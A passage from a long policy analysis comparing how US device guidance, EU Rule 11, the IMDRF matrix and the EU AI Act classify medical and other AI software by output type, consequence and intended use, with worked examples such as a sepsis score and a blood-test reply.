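| Instruction | 180 | 144 | 14 |

Suppose a regulator requires 600 test cases for information and 1,800 for instructions, and treats the red band as information because it contains no instruction. The company avoids 1,200 test cases by replacing the instruction with the band, although its users behave almost as before.

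The company could save the same amount by showing only the percentage. That would prevent 96 needless visits, but 24 more people would stay at home with a heart attack. Few people would dispute that missing a heart attack is more than four times as bad as a needless visit. If it is, the change would make the product more harmful while reducing the duties that apply to it.

A sliding scale would remove most of the incentive to replace the instruction with the band. If the regulator required 20 test cases for every percentage point of people who acted on the display, the percentage display would need 600 cases, the band 1,600 and the instruction 1,800. The switch would then save only 200 cases.

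Companies could estimate these shares before launch by showing volunteers different displays of the same results, giving the Chamber more objective evidence than a reviewer's impression. The estimates would be rough, since volunteers imagining chest pain may be calmer than people who have it. The comparison also has to use the same model throughout. With a more accurate model, more people might go to hospital simply because they had better information.

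Even the sliding scale would favour the percentage, because the percentage is less directive. To correct for that, a regulator has to consider the harm of doing too little as well as the harm of doing too much. The FDA is considering both for software that tells people whether to seek more urgent care. Hall Render describes the harms as delayed treatment from doing too little, and unnecessary care, anxiety and lost trust from doing too much.

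### Output type, consequence and checkability

One practical advantage of basing oversight on output type is that an official can often judge it from a screenshot before anyone has used the product. But the chest-pain app shows how easily a company can change what appears on the screen. Consequence is harder to disguise, and it separates a step count from a potassium level even though both are measurements.

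The consequence of an AI function can be hard to judge in advance, because people use the same output for different decisions. Ranking by consequence also can't separate functions with equally high stakes, such as reporting a potassium level and listing heart drugs. Ranking by how easily a doctor can check the output would separate them. It would put the potassium level under stricter oversight because it is harder to check, whereas graded oversight is stricter for the drug list.

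Checkability isn't enough by itself either. Few people could tell whether a wristband's 8,214 steps should have been 7,900, and the error would hardly matter. A company could attach 60 pages of documentation that nobody has time to read and claim that its output was checkable. A test with planted errors would be harder to pass this way, because it measures the share of errors that users catch.

That share would measure part of what directiveness is supposed to capture. If doctors catch 50% of a model's errors when it displays a score and 30% when it gives an order, they miss 1.4 times as many errors with the order, and the regulator can require more evidence for that reason. If they catch 5% of the errors in a laboratory reading, they miss 1.9 times as many as with the score, although the reading doesn't direct anyone to do anything.

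## European device law: classification by the decision the information serves

The FDA's grid is only a proposal, but the European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its Rule 11 classifies medical software mainly by the decisions people make with its output and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Whether the output is a number or an instruction usually doesn't affect the software's class.

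### How Rule 11 works

Every medical device in the EU belongs to class I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 divides software as follows:

1. Software is in class IIa if its maker intends it to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
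2. Software that monitors physiological processes, such as breathing, is also in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
3. All other medical software is in class I.

If more than one line fits, the highest class applies. A heart monitor can fall in class III if doctors use its readings for decisions that could kill a patient.

Suppose the maker of the heart patient's software intends cardiologists to use the 34%, the 18% and the advice to refer when they decide whether to implant a defibrillator. Implanting one is a surgical intervention, so any of the three outputs would put the software in at least class IIb. One could argue for class III in all three cases, because a patient wrongly left without a defibrillator could die. American law could treat each output differently.

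The regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), also defines "direct diagnosis", a term used in its other classification rules, in a way that applies regardless of the output's form. A device allows direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis itself or provides "decisive information" for one. But the class still depends on the intended purpose, so the maker of the ejection-fraction software would have a better case for class IIa if it sold the software only for describing how well a heart pumps.

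COCIR (2017), the trade association for Europe's medical imaging and health IT industries, objected that Rule 11 classifies software by how severe the harm could be, without regard to how probable it is. Suppose one program causes a death once in ten million uses, and another causes a serious but reversible deterioration once in a thousand. The first is in class III and the second in class IIb, although over ten million uses the second would seriously harm 10,000 people. The objection is sound, but a maker has to know the class before it can plan its testing, and nobody has a good estimate of the probability before the testing is done.

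### What each class requires

All medical devices must meet the same general safety and performance requirements. A device's class determines who checks this and how often. Makers of most class I devices certify the devices themselves. Makers of other devices need a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check products before they go on sale.

| Class | Check before sale | Safety reports |
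|---|---|---|
| I | The maker's own, with a few exceptions | Updated when necessary |
| IIa | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and reads the technical file of one device from each broad category | At least every two years |
| IIb | The same, but with one file from each narrower group of devices | At least once a year |
| III | A notified body reads the file of every device, and the maker normally has to run a clinical study | At least once a year |

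Requirements increase most from class I to IIa, where an outside body first becomes involved, and from IIb to III. A company with five similar class IIb programs might have only one file examined before launch, but if the programs were in class III, all five files would be examined and the company would probably need new clinical studies.

### Snitem: software that checks prescriptions

Software is classified only if it counts as a medical device. The leading case on this question is *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2017 under the regulation's predecessor. Philips sold intensive care software that warned doctors about contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. France required a national certificate for prescription software. Philips and Snitem, a French trade association, argued that France could not demand a second approval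 because the software already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

The French court asked whether such software could be a medical device, since it does not act in or on the human body. The Court of Justice held that it could, because at least one function used an individual patient's data for a medical purpose. Software that only stores or transmits data would not qualify, and the parts of a larger program that have no medical purpose do not need the CE mark.

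The judges did not have to decide whether "this dose is too high" is information or advice. Their ruling also helped Philips. Classifying its product as a device imposed European duties but removed a French one, because a device with a CE mark can be sold throughout the EU without further national certification.

Software that checks a patient's prescription, like the digoxin software in the FDA's example, is a device in the EU, and under Rule 11 it will usually be in class IIa or higher. In the US, the digoxin software is not a device if doctors can review the basis for its warnings.

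### Extra duties for measurement

One part of the regulation does depend on output type, and it adds duties for measurement. Diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function must be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and their makers must state the limits of that accuracy. Devices with a measuring function must also give values in legal units, such as degrees Celsius.

This is close to the metrologists' rule on reporting uncertainty. But the maker can put the accuracy in the instructions, so a cardiologist may still see only "34%" on her screen. A single accuracy figure can also hide differences in accuracy between patients, like those researchers found with pulse oximeters.

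A traditional glass thermometer and a walking stick are both in class I. The maker of the walking stick can certify it alone, but the maker of the thermometer needs a notified body to check that it meets the metrological requirements. The notified body doesn't review anything else, so the extra burden is modest. This requirement has little effect on software at present, because software that measures something for a diagnosis is normally in class IIa or above and needs a notified body anyway.

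### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the FDA and the European Commission, published a framework for ranking medical software in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the importance of the software's information to the decision. There are three levels of importance:

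- *Treat or diagnose*: people use the information to take immediate or near-term action.
- *Drive clinical management*: the information helps with treatment or diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease, and so guides the next step.
- *Inform clinical management*: the information sets out options or gathers relevant facts, but does not trigger immediate or near-term action.

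Slides from IMDRF (2014) define a critical situation as one where accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious situation, accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions. In a non-serious situation, accuracy is important but not critical.

EU guidance on software, published by the European Commission, uses this matrix to interpret Rule 11. The table gives the IMDRF category, from 1 (lowest) to 4, followed by the EU class. The IMDRF uses Roman numerals for its categories, but the table uses Arabic numerals to avoid confusion with the EU classes.

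| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4, class III | 3, class IIb | 2, class IIa |
| Serious | 3, class IIb | 2, class IIa | 1, class IIa |
| Non-serious | 2, class IIa | 1, class IIa | 1, class IIa |

The columns do not match measurement, inference and recommendation, although they look like graded oversight. A list of treatment options can fall under "inform" even though it recommends something, and a number that determines which patient a doctor sees first would fall under "drive". The guidance's 2019 edition assigned class IIa to software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor, and class IIb to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats, if a physician uses the result to guide a diagnosis.

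IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds to the 2014 concepts. According to RAPS (2025), the forum does not want the document used as a checklist or a prescriptive way of determining risk, and it advises makers to reconsider the risks when they update their software. The document doesn't assign classes, so a company that needs to classify its software still has to use the 2014 matrix.

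### One sepsis score, three possible classes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Suppose hospital software reads a patient's records and shows her doctor a 31% chance that she has sepsis.

The doctor will use the score to decide whether to start antibiotics, so the software is in at least class IIa. If the score is falsely low, the doctor may wait and the patient may die. Read literally, Rule 11 therefore puts the software in class III. The class would be the same if the screen displayed "Start antibiotics now", because the decision and the possible harm are the same.

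The matrix can give a lower class. Sepsis is a critical situation, but a score that picks up early signs of disease "drives" care, which leads to class IIb. If the maker describes the score as background for a doctor who is already assessing the patient, it may claim that the score only "informs" care, which leads to class IIa. That claim would be hard to defend, because a sepsis score is of little use unless it affects what doctors do in the next few hours. An output that says "Start antibiotics now" would probably count as treating and stay in class III. So the directiveness of the output can affect its class under the guidance, although it makes no difference under the literal rule.

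Makers seem to avoid the literal reading of Rule 11, which would put every program that could contribute to a death in class III. The association COCIR reports in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that the EU's device database contained only three class III software items. All three are used to program implanted nerve stimulators and take their class from the implant. The count may be incomplete because registration was not yet compulsory, but it would probably be much higher if makers followed the literal reading.

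COCIR thinks class III is unsuitable for independent software, partly because clinical studies are often a poor way to test diagnostic software and old records may give stronger evidence. This argument is reasonable for software that detects melanoma in photographs, but less convincing for a sepsis score, because old records can't show whether doctors would have acted on the score in time.

### The Commission's new Rule 11

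On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed many amendments to the regulation. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the software changes were meant to match classification more closely to clinical risk and avoid putting software in higher classes than necessary. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the law firm Baker McKenzie expected that some software would move to a lower class and would then no longer need a notified body.

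The wording may not achieve this. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), medical software starts in class I, but three exceptions move it up:

- class III if the patient's situation is critical and there is a risk of death or irreversible harm;
- class IIb if the situation is serious and there is a risk of surgery or a serious decline in health, or if the output drives care in a critical situation;
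- class IIa if the situation is non-serious, or if the output drives care in a serious situation or informs care in a critical or serious one.

The exceptions cover critical, serious and non-serious situations, so it is hard to see what could remain in class I. COCIR makes this complaint, as does Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026).

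The most likely explanation is that the drafters put the matrix into words but left out the phrase "to treat or diagnose". With that phrase restored at the start of each exception, the proposal matches the matrix in eight of its nine cells, counting category 1 as class I and category 4 as class III. The proposal puts the ninth cell, informing care in a serious situation, one class higher. Software that drives or informs care in non-serious situations, such as an app for seasonal allergies, would then be in class I. The sepsis score would be in class IIb or IIa on this reading, but in class III on a literal reading.

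If class I does grow, the duties on measuring devices will matter more for software, because the proposal keeps outside review by a notified body for class I devices that measure. Suppose one app measures how far a patient's knee bends and another recommends exercises for it, and both are in class I. Only the measuring app would need that review, which is the opposite of what graded oversight would require. This is defensible, because the patient can feel that an exercise hurts but can't tell whether a reading of 112 degrees should have been 97.

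### "Inform", "drive" or supervise

Bitkom wants the law to define "inform". Its proposed definition would cover measurements, scores, risk estimates and suggested treatment options, as long as they support a professional and the maker does not intend anyone to follow them without further clinical judgement. All three lines on the heart patient's screen could fit this definition. Bitkom argues that the effect on patients is indirect when a professional remains responsible, but the experiments on automation bias show that a responsible professional can still follow wrong advice.

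COCIR would drop "inform" and "drive" altogether. The current guidance usually requires a notified body in either case, but under the new rule the choice of word could decide whether software needs one at all. Makers write their own statements of intended purpose, so they could simply choose "inform". COCIR would instead classify software by whether a healthcare professional oversees it:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
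|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

An app that lets patients check themselves for a stroke would be in class III, but the same app would drop two classes if a professional oversaw it. COCIR says the oversight has to be real, and that authorities could check whether a professional is able to review and reject the output before anyone acts on it. But it also accepts a looser arrangement, where a doctor monitors the software's overall performance, for example on a dashboard, without confirming each result. A doctor who does that may notice rising error rates but won't stop a wrong dose from reaching a particular patient.

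COCIR's criterion is easier to audit than "inform" and "drive", but it would still depend on what the maker intends. Like the FDA's independent-review criterion, it can also be met when someone has the opportunity to catch errors, even if no one catches them. A notified body could require a test with planted errors before accepting the lower class, though COCIR does not propose one.

### Where the reform stands

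Most of those arguing over Rule 11 want some reform. Irish Medtech (2025), an industry group, called the whole proposal a "critical first step". The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported in June that member states generally welcomed the proposal, although several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

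Some of those simplifications would reduce checks on software that stays in class IIa or IIb. Notified bodies now audit makers at least once a year, but they could wait two years between audits if earlier ones went well and there were no concerns. They would make unannounced visits only if there were concerns about safety data or an authority asked for a visit. These changes would apply equally whether the software produces a blood pressure reading or a treatment plan.

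The main criticism from the other side comes from TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies. In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement of 8 December 2026, it warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would create safety gaps. It would reserve lighter checks for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, just as COCIR's have an interest in avoiding it. But unlike a choice between "inform" and "drive", a good record is at least evidence about a maker's products.

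The member states adopted their negotiating position the same day. The European Parliament's public health committee has also adopted a position, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June the Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the maker of a sepsis score has to classify it under the existing Rule 11.

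## The EU AI Act: output types in the definition, uses in the duties

If the sepsis score uses machine learning, its maker also has to consider the EU's AI Act, which covers medicine, policing, hiring, credit and most other fields. The Act's definition of an AI system lists both predictions and recommendations as outputs, but its heaviest duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. The type of output matters more narrowly, in an exemption for minor tasks, the definition of emotion recognition and a ban on some predictions of crime.

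### What counts as an AI system

Under Article 3(1), an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". "Infers" here describes how the system arrives at its output, so even a program that produces a measurement or a poem can infer in this sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that not every automated decision-making system meets the definition.

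The list does not include measurements, but the words "such as" show that it is not exhaustive. Whether measuring software is an AI system depends on how it produces the figure. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition, first published in February 2025, exclude basic data processing that follows human-written instructions, such as a spreadsheet that calculates an average or a dashboard that totals a company's sales. They also exclude some very simple forecasts, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.

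The table applies this to some familiar outputs. The classifications are interpretations, although the third row closely resembles the Commission's examples.

| Output | How the software produces it | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction of 34% | A cardiologist traces the heart's chamber and the software applies a fixed formula | Probably not |
| Ejection fraction of 34% | A neural network traces the chamber | Yes |
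| Forecast of 40 emergency patients tomorrow | It averages last week's arrivals | Probably not |
| Warning not to prescribe digoxin | It follows a rule that a pharmacist wrote | Probably not |
| Warning not to prescribe digoxin | It uses a model trained on past prescriptions | Yes |

A measurement can therefore fall under the Act while a recommendation falls outside it. One reason to treat learned models differently is that a developer often can't explain what a model has learned, while a pharmacist can explain her own rule. But simple software can also do serious harm. A benefits system that added up pay the way Britain's Universal Credit did would probably not count as an AI system under the Act, because it only follows a fixed rule.

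The boundary of the definition is also vague. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) compares two tools that forward emails to the right department. One looks for keywords in the subject line and is probably not an AI system. The other works out from context whether an email is a complaint or an order renewal, and is more likely to be one. White & Case thinks such tools remain hard to classify even with the Commission's guidelines.

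### High-risk uses

Most AI systems that meet the definition have few duties under the Act. The heavy ones apply to *high-risk* systems, which Article 6 identifies in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces
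- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including public benefits, credit, some insurance and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider also has to test the system for accuracy and monitor it after release. These duties apply whether the system displays a score or gives advice.

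The European Commission has published draft examples for essential services. Some of them are in the table.

| What the AI does | Kind of output | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a person's creditworthiness for a lender | Prediction | High-risk |
| Predicts a group's yearly medical costs to set health insurance premiums | Prediction | High-risk |
| Determines whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay | Inference or decision | Outside the insurance category |
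| Recommends which official should assess a benefits application | Recommendation | Outside the benefits category |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Prediction | Outside the emergency category |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send staff | Prediction and recommendation | High-risk |

The two wildfire systems fit graded oversight, because adding a recommendation makes the software high-risk. But the Commission also doesn't count software as high-risk if it identifies flood-prone regions and suggests how to protect them. The test in this category is whether the software helps to decide when or where to send emergency services. Predicting a fire's path or suggesting a flood wall doesn't do that by itself.

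Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims. An AI system that an insurer used to set the heart patient's premium would fall within the insurance category, but one it used to refuse to pay for her defibrillator would not, even though she would probably care more about the refusal. Data protection law might still help her. A regulator that ranked systems by how close their outputs were to a decision would be unlikely to leave claims off the list.

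Classification depends on intended purpose, but under the draft guidelines a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in the small print if its marketing or examples promote those uses. A customer can also take on the provider's duties, as an employer does if it turns a writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. This partly solves the problem raised by SCHUFA's case, that a developer may not know how its customers rely on an output.

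### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider has to intend the system for at least one of four purposes:

1. performing a narrow procedural task;
2. improving the result of something a person has already done;
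3. detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers.

*Recital 53* (ai-act-law.eu), one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, gives sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications as examples of narrow procedural tasks. Polishing the wording of a finished letter counts as improving earlier human work, and translating documents can count as preparatory.

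The European Commission's draft guidelines classify two chatbots differently, though both answer questions from an official who is deciding whether someone should receive public healthcare or care benefits. The first supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt. The second answers legal questions about the particular application and is high-risk, even though the official makes the final decision. *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory under the Commission's draft.

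This is the closest the Act comes to graded oversight. Information can qualify for the exemption, but neither evaluations nor recommendations can. The division therefore has only two levels, reporting facts and assessing a person.

A simple fact can also decide a case. Suppose a benefit is available only from the age of 65, and a woman born in 1961 applies in December 2026. The chatbot misreads her form and gives her birth year as 1967, so the official refuses the benefit. That error influenced the decision as much as any legal advice could have. The Commission accepts that the official's decision depends on the factual chatbot's answers, which is hard to reconcile with exempting the chatbot as a system that doesn't materially influence the outcome.

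The Commission answers that the official has to review the information. If she checks the form, she will see the correct year. But an official with 60 files to finish by the evening may not check, and the provider has little control over that. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the draft interprets the exemptions narrowly and that human involvement does not change a system's classification. That is true of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, which is high-risk even though an official investigates every flag. But human review is part of the reason for exempting the factual chatbot and software that summarises medical reports.

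The Act is stricter about *profiling*, which in EU law means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, finances, reliability or performance at work. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, however minor its task. Software that predicts which benefit applicants will commit fraud therefore can't be exempt, although software that only sorts their applications by type of form can be.

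This rule does depend on the kind of output, and it rules out an exemption for one kind of inference. It is easier to enforce than a judgement about material influence. But it is hard to reconcile with one of Recital 53's own examples of a system that could be exempt, software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. A strict reader could say that such software evaluates the teacher's performance at work and therefore profiles her. Someone could answer that it checks the grades rather than the teacher, but a headmaster who received a list of anomalies with one teacher's name on it might treat it as a check on her.

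### Smiles, emotions and fatigue

The line between observing and inferring is clearest in the Act's treatment of emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk in most other settings. A provider therefore has a strong reason to argue that its software detects something other than emotions.

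Under Recital 18, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, an emotion recognition system is one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions, such as happiness, anger or shame, from biometric data. The term excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions", such as a smile, unless the system uses them to identify or infer emotions.

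Suppose a shop points a camera at its cashiers. Software that reports "smiling" is outside the definition, but software that reports "happy" is inside it, and the shop may not use that software. The difference is justified because two people watching the video could check whether a cashier smiled, but not whether she was happy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* gives similar reasons. Expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person, so software that infers emotions has limited reliability.

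Now suppose the software only counts smiles. A cashier smiled 212 times on Monday and 90 times on Friday, and her manager concludes that she is unhappy in her job. The software did not infer her feelings, but its count had the effect that the ban is meant to prevent. Whether the shop has broken the law could depend on whether it bought the software to infer employees' emotions, which the output would not show.

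The exclusion of pain and fatigue causes a different problem, because the same measurement could be covered or not depending on its label. A camera in a lorry can measure how often the driver's eyes close and warn that he is tired, which may prevent a crash. A school could take the same measurement of its pupils. If the software labelled them "tired", it would seem to be outside the definition, but if it labelled them "bored", it would probably be inside. Pain is also no easier to read from a face than sadness, because some people in severe pain show very little, so the doubts about reliability in Recital 44 apply to both. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to protect useful medical and safety software than as a claim that physical states are easier to measure.

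Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the scope of the definition "not entirely straightforward". Its example is a call centre that monitors its customers' emotions. The workplace ban does not cover this, but the employer needs safeguards so that the software does not also pick up the emotions of staff. Labelling a customer "angry" could therefore be lawful even where giving the employee on the same call that label would be illegal.

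### Predicting crime

One of the Act's strictest rules applies to a prediction. Article 5(1)(d), in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, bans using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

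For example, police could not use software that estimates from a man's age, address and debts that he has a 70% chance of committing burglary. Once detectives have found a suspect's fingerprints at the scene of a burglary, they could use software to help them work out whether he took part, though that software might still be high-risk. The principle in Recital 42 is that the authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on behaviour that AI predicts from their characteristics.

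Changing the wording of the output would not help the police in the first case. If the screen showed "watch this man" instead of "70%", the software would still have assessed his risk from his profile. Changing the inputs might help, because of the word "solely". Suppose the developer adds the man's burglary conviction from six years ago. Annex III treats some police tools that predict offending as high-risk when they do not rely solely on profiling, so the software could go from banned to permitted while its output stayed the same. An authority ought to be suspicious if the conviction raises the score only from 69% to 70%, but the Act sets no minimum weight for the extra fact.

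The ban also applies only to risk assessments of individuals, so software that predicts burglaries on a particular street will usually fall outside Article 5(1)(d), even if it leads officers to stop the same man more often. In both cases, whether the ban applies depends on the software's inputs and its subject. The ban on a type of prediction is evidence against the view that the law already reserves its strictest treatment for recommendations.

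### What human overseers have to be able to do

Under Article 14, providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system has to enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
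- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A bank's overseer needs these abilities whether the software displays a 62% chance of repayment or advises her to refuse the loan. The article's warning about automation bias also applies equally to information and recommendations. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Autonomy introduces some grading, with extra weight on systems that act rather than advise. For example, software that rejects applicants itself needs different safeguards from software that waits for a loan officer.

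The most specific check in Article 14 applies to an inference. If AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on a station camera to a wanted person, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Suppose each person misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they look at the same blurred picture, they will often make the same mistake, and the figure will be closer to 30%.

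Awareness may also be too weak a remedy for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself rather than only require awareness of it. Experiments on wrong advice support their concern. For example, a loan officer could complete training on automation bias and still approve whatever the software suggests because she has four minutes for each application.

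### The law in late 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties would have begun to apply.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including those on predicting crime from profiling alone and on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
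| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and use it for years without the protections that would apply to an identical model launched a month later. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

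The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were also late. Article 6(5) required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The final version may change the chatbot and wildfire examples, so providers who rely on them now are taking some risk.

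### AI medical devices

The omnibus keeps medical devices in the part of the Act that applies high-risk duties directly. An AI device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, as is the case for classes IIa, IIb and III. The sepsis score is therefore high-risk in any of its three possible classes. The heart patient's software is also high-risk, whether it shows the 34%, the 18% or the advice to refer.

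A maker of such software cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because Article 6(3) applies only to Annex III. Software that measures an ejection fraction for a cardiologist is high-risk, although one could easily describe it as preparing her assessment. Software that summarises medical reports for a benefits official can be exempt. Its prose summary might leave out a crucial sentence, whereas the ejection fraction is a number whose error has been studied.

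If the Commission's proposed changes to Rule 11 moved more software into class I, some of it would leave the AI Act's high-risk category, because most class I devices do not need a notified body. Measuring devices might be an exception, because they need a notified body even in class I. On a literal reading, the app that measures how far a knee bends could therefore be high-risk, while the one that recommends exercises would not be. The legislators probably did not intend this.

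Makers have complained about having to satisfy two laws. The AI Act lets them build its requirements into their existing risk and quality management, and the notified body checks compliance with both laws in one assessment. The omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties can be limited because product law gives at least equivalent protection. Machinery has already moved to a separate part of the Act, under which its own safety law will incorporate the AI requirements. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would do the same for medical devices. Until legislators decide on that proposal, a device maker planning for 2028 has to prepare for duties that apply directly under the AI Act, though they may end up applying through device law instead.

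### Can providers classify themselves out?

A provider can decide without anyone's approval that its system is exempt under Article 6(3). It documents its assessment, registers the system in an EU database and puts it on the market. In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, more than 100 civil society groups objected in a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They argued that a company subject to the law should not be able to decide for itself whether the law applies, and wanted every system used for a listed purpose to be classified as high-risk.

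Their worry about incentives is sound. Suppose complying would cost a provider €300,000, and an authority that caught it misclassifying its system would fine it €2 million and make it comply anyway. On average, the provider saves money by misclassifying if the chance of getting caught is below

300,000 / (2,000,000 + 300,000) ≈ 13%.

The figures are invented, but national authorities with few staff may struggle to check one exempt system in eight.

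Defenders of the exemption can point to several safeguards. National authorities supervise the providers' assessments and can demand the documentation, reclassify a system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Many of the systems that critics worry about most, such as those that score job applicants, are also ineligible for the exemption because of the profiling rule. Refusing the exemption would not usually bring in an outside examiner either, because providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance for most Annex III uses, although they have far more requirements to meet.

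Registration lets authorities and the public see who has claimed an exemption. The Commission had proposed to abolish it for exempt systems, but the omnibus keeps it, and a recital calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The original registration form, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included a short summary of why the system was not high-risk, but the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows that legislators have deleted that item. Someone refused a benefit could still find out that the agency's chatbot performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why its provider thinks so. The deletion saves providers very little work, because they have to write the full assessment anyway.

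Another critic, Raposo (2026), argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. If she is right about the burden, a broader exemption might help small companies with harmless products. Mistakes in self-classification would also do the public more harm, since more systems would depend on self-classification.

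An authority could check some claims without relying on the provider's account. To test the factual chatbot, the authority could give officials 400 realistic applications and have the chatbot state the wrong age in 40 where age decides eligibility. If the officials reached the wrong decision in 30 of the 40, the chatbot would clearly be influencing outcomes, and its provider would have trouble defending the exemption. If they corrected 38 of the errors, the claim that they review the information would be believable, at least for officials who had as much time in their ordinary work as in the test.

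## General assistants: all three kinds of output in one conversation

The benefits official's chatbot has a declared job, so an authority can test how well it does that job. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI model offered for open-ended tasks. Within a few minutes, a user can have it read a number, interpret that number and advise her what to do.

### A blood test, sentence by sentence

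Suppose the heart patient uploads a photo of the printed results of her latest blood test. She adds that she takes 50 mg a day of spironolactone, a heart failure drug that can raise blood potassium. Too much potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The table splits an invented reply into sentences and gives each one its most natural label under the working definitions.

| Sentence in the reply | Label | Why someone might dispute the label |
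|---|---|---|
| Your potassium is 5.6 mmol/L. | Measurement | The laboratory measured it, and the assistant only copied a figure |
| That is above the normal range. | Inference | It only compares two numbers on the page |
| The spironolactone is probably the cause. | Inference | It comes close to telling her to take less |
| About 4% of people like you develop a dangerous heart rhythm within a month. | Prediction | The figure may not come from any data |
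| Many doctors would halve the dose until a repeat test. | Recommendation | Literally, it describes what doctors do |
| I have booked a repeat test for Thursday at 9:10. | Action | It also implies that she can safely wait until Thursday |

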